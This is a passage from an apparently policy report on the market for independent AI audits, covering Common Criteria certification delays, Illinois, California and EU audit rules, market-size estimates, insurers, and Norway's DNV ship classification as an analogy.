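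Britain's decision to stop certifying products was reasonable, because its public bodies could still buy certified products at no cost to the scheme. But it counts against the view that recognition creates an industry. Britain had full recognition and experienced evaluators, and it stopped because too few customers wanted the certificates. If British buyers don't ask for AI assurance, an agreement with foreign accreditors will not sustain that market either.

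### Delay, paperwork and old certificates

Companies complain that certification is slow, and the published evidence supports them. The British government's AI assurance roadmap puts the average at six months to a year. In its *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ* (2024), TrustCB says it expects a project to reach its next evaluation meeting within roughly four to six months. A project that took that long each time would need eight to twelve months to get from the first meeting to the third. Staff shortages make the delays worse. TrustCB warned companies that it might have to cancel their projects if they missed a meeting during the move to EUCC, because its certifiers had so little spare time.

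Costs are harder to establish because laboratories seldom publish their prices. But the governments that signed the 2014 reform accepted that repeated certification was expensive, and acted partly for that reason.

Some of the time spent on certification goes to paperwork. jtsec says consultants can lose a lot of time making sure that a requirement has the same name in every file, because an inconsistency in an evaluation report may delay the certificate. jtsec sells software to prevent such inconsistencies, so it has a reason to stress the problem. But TrustCB, which sells no such product, describes one step in moving to the latest version of the standard as "a formalized ignoring" of a definition that is no longer needed.

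Certified products aren't reliably secure, which makes the paperwork a bigger concern. *SoK* points to three serious flaws, known as ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva, that researchers found in products with high-level certificates. ROCA was a fault in how some Infineon chips generated encryption keys, and it let an attacker work out a secret key from the public one. These cases show that an expensive evaluation can miss a basic fault, but not that certified products are worse than others, because researchers have good reason to examine certified products closely.

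Such a fault can spread widely. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) traced references among 5,394 certificates and found about a dozen certified components that at least 10% of the whole system relies on. They also found certificates that refer to products whose own certificates had been archived.

Updates cause a different problem, because a certificate names an exact version, such as V800R022C00SPC600 of Huawei's ATN routers. When the manufacturer fixes a security hole, the customer may have to choose between the certified version and the patched one. Since June 2019, members have moved certificates to an archive after five years, which warns buyers about very old evaluations but doesn't help with recent patches. A December 2025 amendment to EUCC is meant to help by setting out how a certificate can remain valid when the product changes. It also covers series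 of similar products, which the certification body can choose to certify together, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

Critics also suspect sponsors of choosing lenient laboratories. Sponsors have an obvious incentive to do so, since they choose and pay the laboratory, and recognition lets them choose among countries as well. But certificate counts cannot prove the suspicion, because they would be the same whether Samsung went abroad for speed, expertise or an easier evaluation.

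The main safeguard is the certification body's review, which was easier to trust when a government did it. Under EUCC, private companies can issue certificates, and atsec's certification body plans to certify products that atsec's own laboratories in Sweden and Germany have evaluated. The certification body needed accreditation and official authorisation to do so, and the people involved may be scrupulous, but its review is still a weaker check than one by an organisation with a different owner.

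Despite these problems, companies keep applying. Certificates reached a record 470 in 2023, and the 2024 total of 382 was close to those of 2021 and 2022. Passport offices and defence ministries evidently prefer a slow, imperfect check to relying on a manufacturer's own claims.

### A chip and a model

A chip is much easier to certify than an AI model. The design stays the same for years, and the laboratory can buy samples, cut them open and assume that the next million chips will be nearly identical. A developer can change a model's safeguards overnight without telling anyone. In September 2026, OpenAI released three GPT-6 models within 19 days. If an evaluator waited four months between meetings, many customers would have stopped using the model by the next one.

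Common Criteria evaluates a fixed version of a product at one point in time, which *SoK* says fits poorly with cloud services, continuous updates and AI components. Members have begun to adapt, publishing guidance on evaluating products in the cloud in 2024 and revising it a year later. For AI, it would probably make more sense to certify the developer's process for testing changes and to retest the model often than to issue a five-year certificate for one version.

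The way smart-card laboratories divide their work is more useful. One laboratory evaluates the chip, and another can then evaluate a bank card built on it without repeating that work. A tester in Singapore assessing a bank's AI system could similarly rely on someone else's audit of the underlying model. The model's developer would have to tell the tester exactly which version the bank was using and when that changed. The tester would also have to check whether the bank's own training or instructions had altered the model's behaviour. As with the ROCA vulnerability, a fault that the first auditor missed would end up in every product built on the model.

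If countries begin by recognising each other's AAL-1 reports, the 2014 reform suggests they should leave deeper audits to smaller groups that have agreed on methods for a narrow subject. Britain and South Korea, for example, might accept each other's AAL-2 findings on cyberattacks long before they agreed on how to judge a company's safety culture. Their experts would need to watch each other at work, as members of Common Criteria do.

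The Dutch laboratories' skills may be most useful for checking the hardware that AI runs on. Evaluators in Delft have spent years attacking hardware designed to resist tampering. The chip inspections proposed for AAL-4 would need these skills, as would checking that secure enclaves are secure. A country with this expertise could sell it without seeing a model's weights, and its findings would not go out of date with each new model release. It would have few customers for now, because no government or developer has agreed to an AAL-4 audit.

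## Which rules make frontier developers buy outside assessment

Nobody has ordered an AAL-4 audit, but simpler audits of frontier developers will soon have guaranteed customers. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Six American companies have promised the White House to use outside auditors or evaluators, and developers that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed to outside evaluations of their most capable models. None of these rules or commitments reserves the work for firms from a particular country, though some will make it much easier for American firms to win.

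| Rule | Must a developer buy outside assessment? | Key date | May a firm based in a middle power do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, an audit every year | 1 January 2028 | Yes, but the developer may insist on reviews at its offices |
| California SB 813 | No | Criteria for assessors due by 1 January 2028 | Probably, depending on the criteria |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register to do some audits | 1 January 2029 | Yes, after registering |
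| Virginia HB 797 | No, it only orders a study | Bill possible in early 2027 | There is no work yet |
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally required | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes, if a developer chooses it |
| Federal proposals | Not in force | None | Unsettled |
| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 | Yes |

### The Illinois audit

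The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers". A company is covered if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total. South Korea uses the same computing threshold for its rules on very large models, and ITIF's objection to that threshold also applies to the Illinois act.

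Each large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without human supervision, or a model that escapes control. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects its model weights and manages models that only its staff use.

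The developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor needs proven competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase American accountants use for financial audits. Frontier safety has no such standards yet, so the first auditors will have to work out what the phrase requires.

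Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The act does not mention access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that it must test the model to check the developer's results, and the developer could reply that the records are enough. The developer may ban copying and note-taking, or make the auditor read documents at the developer's premises.

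The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any serious departures and assess its internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and name everyone who worked on the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

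This audit covers the whole company, as an AAL-2 audit would, but it may not go as deep. It also depends heavily on a plan that the company writes. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that developers comply with their own standards. A developer with vague promises could pass more easily than one with demanding ones. The audit should still catch a company that skipped its own safety tests to meet a launch date.

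The Latham & Watkins law firm note *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Illinois attorney general can bring a case. The maximum for a first violation is nearly 50 times the largest fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act, but at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. It is also about equal to the lowest cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit, so a company that cared only about money might skip one audit but would lose money by skipping them repeatedly.

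A firm in Seoul or London could do this work because the act has no nationality or licensing rule. It also lets auditors contract for expertise, so a small firm could bring in university researchers. Publication would help newcomers, since a good report with their name on it would advertise the firm to other developers. A state-linked firm would need to take more care over the ban on financial interests. Resaro, for example, would have to check whether the ban covers any shares that its founder, Temasek, holds in a developer.

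The bigger obstacle is that developers choose their auditors, and hiring an American firm spares them the travel and export-control problems of hiring a foreign one.

### California's register and Virginia's study

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework in his law, SB 813, voluntary. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. A state agency then has a year to decide how an auditor can become an "independent verification organisation", a status for those with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also set out how an auditor could lose that status, for example through a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

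An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to pay for certification. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. The earlier rule could have created far more business for assessors, because a developer facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would pay $1 million for that protection. It would also have tempted developers to look for a lenient certifier, so the change may have made the system more credible as well as smaller.

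AB 1405 requires California to open a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" audit without being on it. The definition in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A voluntary test of a chatbot would fall outside this definition, and an Illinois audit probably would too, because auditors must list the California laws under which they work. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, describes the law more broadly, as a ban on all unregistered AI audits.

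To register, a firm must pay an annual fee, describe its services and procedures, and list any accreditations. It has to keep its audit records for ten years, and each report must explain what the auditor could not examine. California-licensed accountants can meet the law's reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards.

SB 813 has no nationality rule, so foreign firms can apply. A British firm could put its UKAS accreditation on the public register, though a listing there is not an endorsement by California. SB 813 also directs the agency to consider international standards and, where practicable, to accept reports that auditors prepared for similar rules elsewhere, so a report for a British regulator might save some work in California. The accountants' route mainly helps the large accounting networks, which already employ licensed Californians. A specialist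 like AIDX could still apply but would have to satisfy the rules directly, which means more paperwork.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing for independent AI auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027, and thinks the technology industry around Washington could make Virginia a good place for new auditing firms. A licensing law would matter to foreign auditors if it required a local office, much as Singapore's scheme requires business activity in Singapore.

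According to the NYU Stern Center, New York's legislature initially passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law. The requirement was removed before it took effect, after months of negotiations in which the industry had a strong influence.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process.

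*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, but a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That could deter companies more than a $1 million fine, at least while Trump is in office and interested in the accord.

The accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor or what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and certified Anthropic's AI management, so it would benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the gap. A developer that can choose any evaluator does not have to look for a good one, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals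 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that even good evaluators find it hard to build tests that reliably measure what they intend.

The companies agreed on deadlines in early December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they presumably need to audit against, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

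The published terms don't stop developers from choosing a foreign firm. But the White House announced the deadlines on 3 December, four weeks before developers must hire an assessor. They can't check a new supplier's security and negotiate a contract over confidential records that quickly, so most will probably choose a firm they already know. Apollo could be a candidate, since it has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A new firm in Seoul has almost no chance of being hired in this first round.

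### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress has not passed a law that requires frontier audits or stops the states from requiring them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contains a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The draft shows that some members of Congress are considering a national system, but it is still far from becoming law.

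The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. It was still only a proposal in July, when the AI policy database AGORA summarised it in *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The administration can also challenge state laws in court. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 created a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge. The Justice Department set up a task force the following month to bring the cases, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the Illinois audit remains due unless Congress or a court intervenes.

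If Congress overrode the state rules without requiring audits of its own, the Illinois audit market would disappear, possibly before the first audit. A federal audit law could create a larger and steadier market. The Illinois act lets developers comply with a federal rule instead, provided that rule requires independent audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The accord would not qualify in its present form, because it has no comparable system for reporting incidents.

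A federal law could also be worse for foreign auditors than no law. Illinois legislators set no nationality requirement, but Congress might restrict the work to American citizens or firms with American security clearances. The federal government asked developers to keep models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them, so it might well want such a restriction.

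### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, poses this risk.

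Signatories must test these models for four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the models. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they test for, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect the developer's secrets.

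The code allows two exceptions. One lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous ability. A cheaper version of an existing model can meet that condition, but a new flagship seldom will, because it normally scores higher than its predecessor.

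The other exception applies when a developer has searched early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release. This exception is easier to abuse because the developer judges who is qualified. Britain or Singapore could make it harder to use by publishing a list of evaluators with proven skills and good security, since a developer would then struggle to claim that none existed.

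The code also calls for signatories to give outside evaluators free access to their models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluations done through this access bring in no fees, but they would give a new firm practice on frontier models and a record to show future clients.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order changes. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that broke its promise in the code to use evaluators would not automatically breach the Act, but it would lose an easy way to show that it had complied.

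The Act itself requires developers to evaluate these models but doesn't require them to hire outsiders. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it must show compliance in other ways. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes the commitment on outside evaluators.

Evaluators do not need to be based in the EU or covered by a trade agreement, as a notified body from outside the EU would. A London or Singapore firm skilled in testing for one of the four risks could therefore work under the code now. American export rules might still block its access to a model, but the code gives the developer a reason to ask the US government for permission.

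### What the market could be worth

Nobody publishes the total value of frontier audits. The 2028 estimates below assume that each developer buys the annual audit that Illinois requires and pays for outside evaluations of some of its new models under the EU code.

| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Price of an Illinois audit | $300,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
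| Illinois audits, total | $1.5 million | $8 million | $24 million |
| New models needing outside evaluation, per developer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Price of evaluations, per model | $100,000 | $250,000 | $600,000 |
| EU evaluations, total | $1 million | $8 million | $43.2 million |
| Both markets | $2.5 million | $16 million | $67.2 million |

The low count of developers covers all the accord's signatories except Nvidia, whose main business is chips. The high count allows for Microsoft, Amazon and several large Chinese companies. Using the same count for both markets is a simplification, because the EU's threshold is lower but not every developer has signed the code.

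The $300,000 and $1 million prices for an Illinois audit are the lowest estimates Brundage and his co-authors give for AAL-1 and AAL-2. The $2 million price is a guess, because they give no upper limit for AAL-2. For a model evaluation, $100,000 would pay four specialists for a month at the rate assumed earlier, and $600,000 is the top of the AAL-1 range.

The accord adds nothing to the 2028 figures, because a developer can use one auditor for both the accord and Illinois. It matters more in 2027, when six audits at $300,000 to $1 million each would bring in $1.8 million to $6 million.

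At $300,000 a year each, the middle estimate would pay for about 53 specialists worldwide and the high estimate for 224. Developers may buy more than the rules require. OpenAI used three private testers for GPT-6 Astra alone, which is a reason to take the high estimate seriously. But the number of covered developers could fall if companies merge or learn to train leading models below the Illinois threshold.

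### Insurers and business customers

Companies that use AI could bring assessors far more work than these rules do. In October 2026, the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, announced a joint service for companies that sell such agents. Desai says it combines two checks. The first is a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls, typically over security and customers' data. The second is AIUC-1 certification, which adds technical tests of the agents that assessors repeat every quarter as the risks change.

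The service should appeal to buyers because many already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so a purchasing department can add a line about AI to a form it already uses. The quarterly tests also help with products that change after certification.

An insurer also cares about the result because it pays when the agent makes an expensive mistake. Suppose a bank wants $10 million of cover, and that testing, with the repairs that follow, cuts the yearly chance of a full loss from 2% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $100,000 a year, so up to $100,000 of testing would pay for itself, enough for four tests the size of Vulcan's work on Jingjai. Insurers have little experience of losses caused by AI agents, so their first estimates of these chances will be rough.

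If a thousand businesses each bought four such tests a year, they would spend $100 million, more than the high estimate for the whole frontier market. A thousand is only an illustration, and repeat tests should cost less than the first. But potential buyers include banks, hospitals and retailers worldwide, whereas the frontier market has perhaps a dozen customers.

Firms in middle powers already test applications for business clients and could do much of this work. They would find it harder to lead SOC 2 engagements in the American market, because accountants sign the reports and the AICPA sets the standards for them. A Singaporean specialist could do the technical tests for an accounting firm, or British and Singaporean insurers could recognise their own testing scheme. Recognition by insurers would do more for a domestic industry, but insurers would want evidence that the tests predict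 losses before offering lower premiums.

### American auditors or foreign ones

American rules will probably favour American auditors, though none does so explicitly. These auditors are near the developers, the accountants among them already have California licences, and American staff are less likely to run into export controls. Firms hired under the accord in December 2026 will also know their clients' systems by the time Illinois requires an audit in 2028, so a developer would need a good reason to switch to an unfamiliar firm from a country such as South Korea.

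On the other hand, there is some reason to expect foreign customers to want an opinion from outside the United States. The US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the published Illinois reports may omit material for US national security reasons. A ministry in Delhi or a bank in Frankfurt will not know how much the omitted material matters, and might reasonably prefer an auditor that has no ties to the US government and has seen the full report.

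But foreign customers can't commission such an audit unless the developer agrees, and few are large enough to insist. There is little sign that customers outside the United States have objected to Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because an American firm issued it. Developers would have more reason to agree to a foreign audit if several governments jointly required one in their purchasing rules, since refusing could then lose them a large group of contracts.

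American firms are therefore more likely to dominate Illinois audits than evaluations under the EU code. For a European evaluation, a firm with a rare skill can work on one risk for a few weeks, mostly from its own office, and developers have no reason under the EU rule to prefer an American firm. Foreign specialists could also join Illinois audits as subcontractors, as Apollo might if an American lead auditor needed someone to test for deception. If foreign firms won a tenth of the Illinois audits by value and half of the European evaluations, they would earn a total of $4.8 million a year under the middle estimate, enough to employ 16 specialists.

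## How Norway built a global ship classification firm

Insurers have created an assurance industry before. In 1864, Norwegian insurance companies founded Det Norske Veritas (DNV) to judge the condition of ships. DNV now works in more than 100 countries and is probably the best example of an assessor from a smaller country winning customers around the world. It also certifies AI management systems, but none of its known clients is a frontier AI developer.

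### How a ship gets its class

Suppose a Greek company orders a tanker from a South Korean shipyard. The company hires a classification society, a private organisation that writes technical rules for ships and checks whether ships follow them. The society's engineers compare the design with its rules, and its surveyors visit the yard during construction. If the tanker passes, the society assigns it a class and issues a certificate. Surveyors return at set intervals to look for problems such as corrosion, and the society can withdraw the class if the owner refuses to make repairs.

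Shipowners pay for classification because a ship without a class is hard to use. Ship registers and marine insurers generally require a class certificate, some ports ask for one, and companies that hire or buy ships want to see one.

Surveyors also work for governments. The country that registers a ship, its flag state, must by law ensure that qualified people inspect it. The main treaty on safety at sea lets flag states delegate those inspections, as La Mattina (2016) explains in *Judicial Developments in the Erika Case*. About 130 maritime authorities have authorised DNV to carry them out. A surveyor can therefore use a single visit to check a ship against DNV's rules for the owner and against international law for a flag state such as Panama.

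### From insurers' association to global company

DNV's founders wanted a national alternative to foreign classification societies, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Norwegians had been insuring ships through local mutual associations since 1806. Members paid for one another's losses, so each had a reason to keep bad ships out.

DNV loosened its ties to the insurers in 1907 and became an ordinary classification society. It moved into the oil business in 1970, became an independent foundation in 1978 and began certifying management systems around 1990. In 2013 it merged with Germanischer Lloyd, a society that 600 German shipowners, shipbuilders and insurers had founded in Hamburg in 1867. The merged company was the largest classification society in the world.

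In 2025, DNV had 15,380 employees and revenue of NOK 35.3 billion (about $3.4 billion). Its maritime business brought in a third of that, slightly less than its energy business. In the mid-2010s, DNV classed about 13,000 ships and offshore units, or 21% of the world fleet by tonnage. It reported in its annual results that it had 26% of the market for classing new ships in 2025.

An independent Norwegian foundation owns all of DNV. The Dutch laboratories that test smart cards send their profits to foreign parents, but the foundation used some of its money in 2025 to set up a NOK 2 billion fund for scientific research. DNV is still a commercial business, and it shared almost NOK 1.5 billion of its 2025 profit with employees, an average of about NOK 95,000 each, which gives them some financial reason to keep clients happy.

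### What the fleet and the insurers explain

By 1883, Norway had the third-largest merchant fleet in the world, which gave DNV customers at home and plenty of ships to learn from. But a large fleet isn't enough. Greek shipowners control the world's largest fleet, yet Greece's classification society, the Hellenic Register of Shipping, has only about 120 employees. It opened in 1919, 55 years after DNV, and the older societies may already have been too far ahead to catch.

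Insurers' need for information better explains why DNV was founded. Suppose sound ships have a 2% chance of sinking each year, rotten ships have a 6% chance, and a quarter of ships are rotten. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge every owner at least 3% of the ship's value. A rival that can recognise sound ships will offer their owners a price nearer 2%. The first insurer will then be left insuring the rotten ships at half the price it needs to charge.

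Insurers use a classification society's information to set fair prices, and they have good reason to want it to be accurate because they pay when a ship sinks. Insurers gave up much of their control of DNV in 1907, so that control can't explain most of DNV's growth. But they remained important to its business because shipowners still needed a class to get insurance.

### Research, delegation and common rules

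DNV credits much of its later success to science. Georg Vedeler became managing director in 1951, and two years later DNV published new rules based on engineering theory. Theory helps most with new designs, because there is no record of similar ships to go by. DNV opened a research department in 1954, which probably made it easier to move into offshore oil. It was also lucky that companies discovered oil off Norway at about that time, which gave it another large market at home.

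DNV has promised to spend 6% of its revenue on research and development from 2026. On its 2025 revenue, that would be about NOK 2.1 billion, more than twice the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. However, this history is DNV's own account, and as an engineering company it may overstate the importance of engineering. Mergers also contributed a lot to its growth. DNV made 23 acquisitions between 2021 and 2025, and half of its present staff joined during those years.

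Delegation by flag states brought classification societies steady work and gave foreign owners a reason to use them. It also made it harder for newcomers to compete, since they need surveyors in ports around the world before they can offer a similar service. But DNV's main rivals also do this work, so delegation explains the industry's size better than it explains DNV's lead. Delegation is probably the easiest of these causes for a government to copy, since a ministry can delegate inspections without owning a fleet.

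Common rules made Norwegian classification useful abroad. In 1930 an international convention recommended that classification societies make their standards as uniform as possible. More than 50 organisations now offer classification, but the 12 members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) set the standards for over 90% of the world's cargo tonnage. A shipowner who chooses DNV over a British or Japanese member can expect ports and insurers to accept DNV's certificate. Shared minimum standards also make it harder for owners to find a leading society with easier rules, but they can still look for a more lenient surveyor.

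### The *Erika*

On 12 December 1999, the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled heavy fuel oil along the west coast of France. The ship had a Maltese flag, an Italian manager and a class certificate from RINA, an Italian member of IACS. RINA had renewed the certificate the month before, despite notes of substantial corrosion in a ballast tank.

Experts working for the French courts concluded that corrosion had made the disaster inevitable and that RINA should have been able to detect how bad the corrosion was during its 1999 surveys, according to the marine insurer ITIC. RINA spread the blame more widely. Its investigators thought that an initial crack low in the hull had grown for 18 hours because people misjudged and mishandled it, according to MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*. Both accounts could be partly true, but the court's experts deserve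 more weight because RINA was defending itself.

RINA worked under a private contract with the shipowner. If it had refused the certificate, the ship would have been out of service and the owner might have gone to another society. RINA need not have knowingly passed a bad ship to keep a client, since a careless survey could have had the same result. But the owner paid for the survey, and the towns on the French coast had no say in who did it or how thorough it was.

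The certificate also gave others an excuse for the spill. Total, the oil company whose subsidiary had chartered the ship, argued that it was not to blame because RINA had certified the *Erika* as sound, according to The Maritime Executive's *French Oil Company Guilty But Not Responsible for ERIKA oil Spill* (2011). A bank could make a similar argument about a harmful AI system if an assessor had approved it.

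About 120 parties together claimed more than €1 billion in damages. RINA had two main defences. It said it had been acting for Malta and so shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts. It also relied on an international convention that makes the shipowner liable for oil spills and protects people who provide services to the ship, unless they act recklessly or mean to cause the damage.

The courts rejected both defences. The Paris appeal court accepted in 2010 that a society doing public work could have immunity, but found that RINA had waived it, partly by taking an active part in the criminal investigation. France's highest court agreed in 2012. It also held that the convention can protect classification societies, but did not protect RINA, because RINA had been reckless. RINA and the other defendants were jointly liable, so the victims could demand the full amount from any of them. La Mattina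 thinks the courts were determined to find more parties to pay and did not fully examine whether RINA's conduct had caused the sinking.

Immunity came up again after the ferry *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. RINA had certified that ship too, and claimed immunity because it had been acting for Panama. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that survivors and victims' families could sue in Italy, according to Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel*. Italy's Supreme Court later let the claim go ahead, as Lloyd's List's *Compensation claim against Rina can be heard, Italian Supreme Court rules* reports. Neither ruling decided whether RINA's work had contributed to the disaster.

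The EU responded to the sinking of the *Erika* by tightening its rules on classification societies and speeding up the removal of single-hull tankers. In 2002 it created the European Maritime Safety Agency, which inspects the societies' offices and work. Further rules in 2009 let the European Commission fine societies or withdraw their recognition. When an owner changes society, the old one must give the new one the ship's complete records, which makes it harder to hide a bad survey by switching. Owners still pay the societies that survey their ships, and experiments in other industries have found that this arrangement can affect what auditors report.

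Port inspectors can board a foreign ship whichever classification society its owner chose to certify it, and a group of mainly European port authorities uses the inspection results to rate the societies. For 2021 to 2023, the group rated one small society, the International Register of Shipping, as a medium performer. A similar public record for AI auditors would help buyers see which auditors' clients kept having serious failures.

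### DNV's work on AI

DNV published a voluntary recommended practice, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, in 2023, before most governments had plans for an AI assurance industry. It explains how to learn more about a system's behaviour and so increase confidence that the system will meet expectations.

A position paper from DNV (2026) develops the idea for dangerous industrial work. For a self-steering ferry, assessors would study the AI together with the crew, the engines and the surrounding traffic. They would divide the risks into manageable parts and link each claim, such as "the ferry keeps a safe distance from other boats", to evidence. They would update the evidence as the software or conditions changed. DNV already has customers for this kind of work, and in 2025 it launched class rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships.

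DNV's usual certificates, which last three to five years, are a poor fit for AI. When it launched its guidance, DNV warned that each new piece of data could invalidate such a certificate for an AI system. It therefore wants assurance to continue while the system is in use. This is sensible, but clients would have to give assessors regular access and keep paying them.

Most of DNV's known AI clients have bought a more conventional product, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how they manage AI. The Dutch accreditor approved DNV for this work, and the IT services company Cognizant was DNV's first client to get an accredited certificate. Other certified clients include the consultancy Metyis and South Korea's Bespin Global, whose certificate covers its whole AI business, according to VentureSquare. The Chinese phone maker HONOR also has a certificate, for which DNV looked at five applications on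 HONOR's devices. Demand rose sharply in 2025, though DNV has not said how many certificates it issued.

DNV also audits AI suppliers, using interviews and documents. DNV's *AI vendor capability assessment* tells clients that the audit will help "position your organization as a leader", a questionable promise to make before seeing the evidence. DNV's investment arm buys stakes in start-ups that work on trust in AI, so DNV would need to avoid auditing those companies, or at least disclose the stake in its reports.

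None of this is an audit of a frontier developer in Brundage and colleagues' sense, and DNV does not appear to have done one. OpenAI was at the San Francisco launch of the position paper to join a discussion, according to DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance*.

Other established inspectors have noticed the gap. In *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, Germany's TÜV-Verband, whose members inspect cars, lifts and other machines, calls for independent tests of frontier AI and for inspectors to build the skills to do them. Its members would like to sell those tests, but they also have long experience of checking dangerous machines.

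### Where the comparison breaks down

DNV shows that foreign customers will trust a firm from a smaller country to assess expensive and dangerous equipment. They trust DNV partly because other governments recognise its work and its main competitors follow similar rules. A middle power could try to arrange both for AI, but DNV's early advantages would be much harder to reproduce.

Norway had hundreds of shipowners and a large fleet, whereas most middle powers have no frontier models. Having few potential clients limits an auditor's experience and makes it harder to stay independent. DNV has about 100,000 customers and can afford to lose one, but a frontier auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if it upset one of them and that client left.

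AI auditors also have a harder time getting access than ship surveyors do. A shipowner lets a surveyor into the ballast tanks because a ship without a class can't easily get insurance or work, but a frontier developer can sell its model without a certificate. Ships also have to enter foreign ports, where local officials can inspect them, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers.

Insurers would struggle to do for frontier AI what they did for ships. In the earlier example, an insurer with 1,000 ships would see about 30 sink each year, 15 of them from the 250 rotten ones. Within a few years, it would know whether a society's classes predicted losses. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, and a catastrophe at one of them would do too much harm for insurers to rely on such events for data. One faulty model could also harm thousands of businesses on the same day, so an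 insurer could not count on premiums from its other policies to cover the losses.

Ordinary AI applications are more like ships, because thousands of banks, hospitals and factories use them and most failures will be small enough for an insurer to survive and learn from. Some insurers already cover AI agents. If they shared anonymous claims records with assessors, both could find out which tests predict expensive mistakes. A country with many insured users could start building these records without a frontier developer of its own.

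## Who pays the auditor and why it matters

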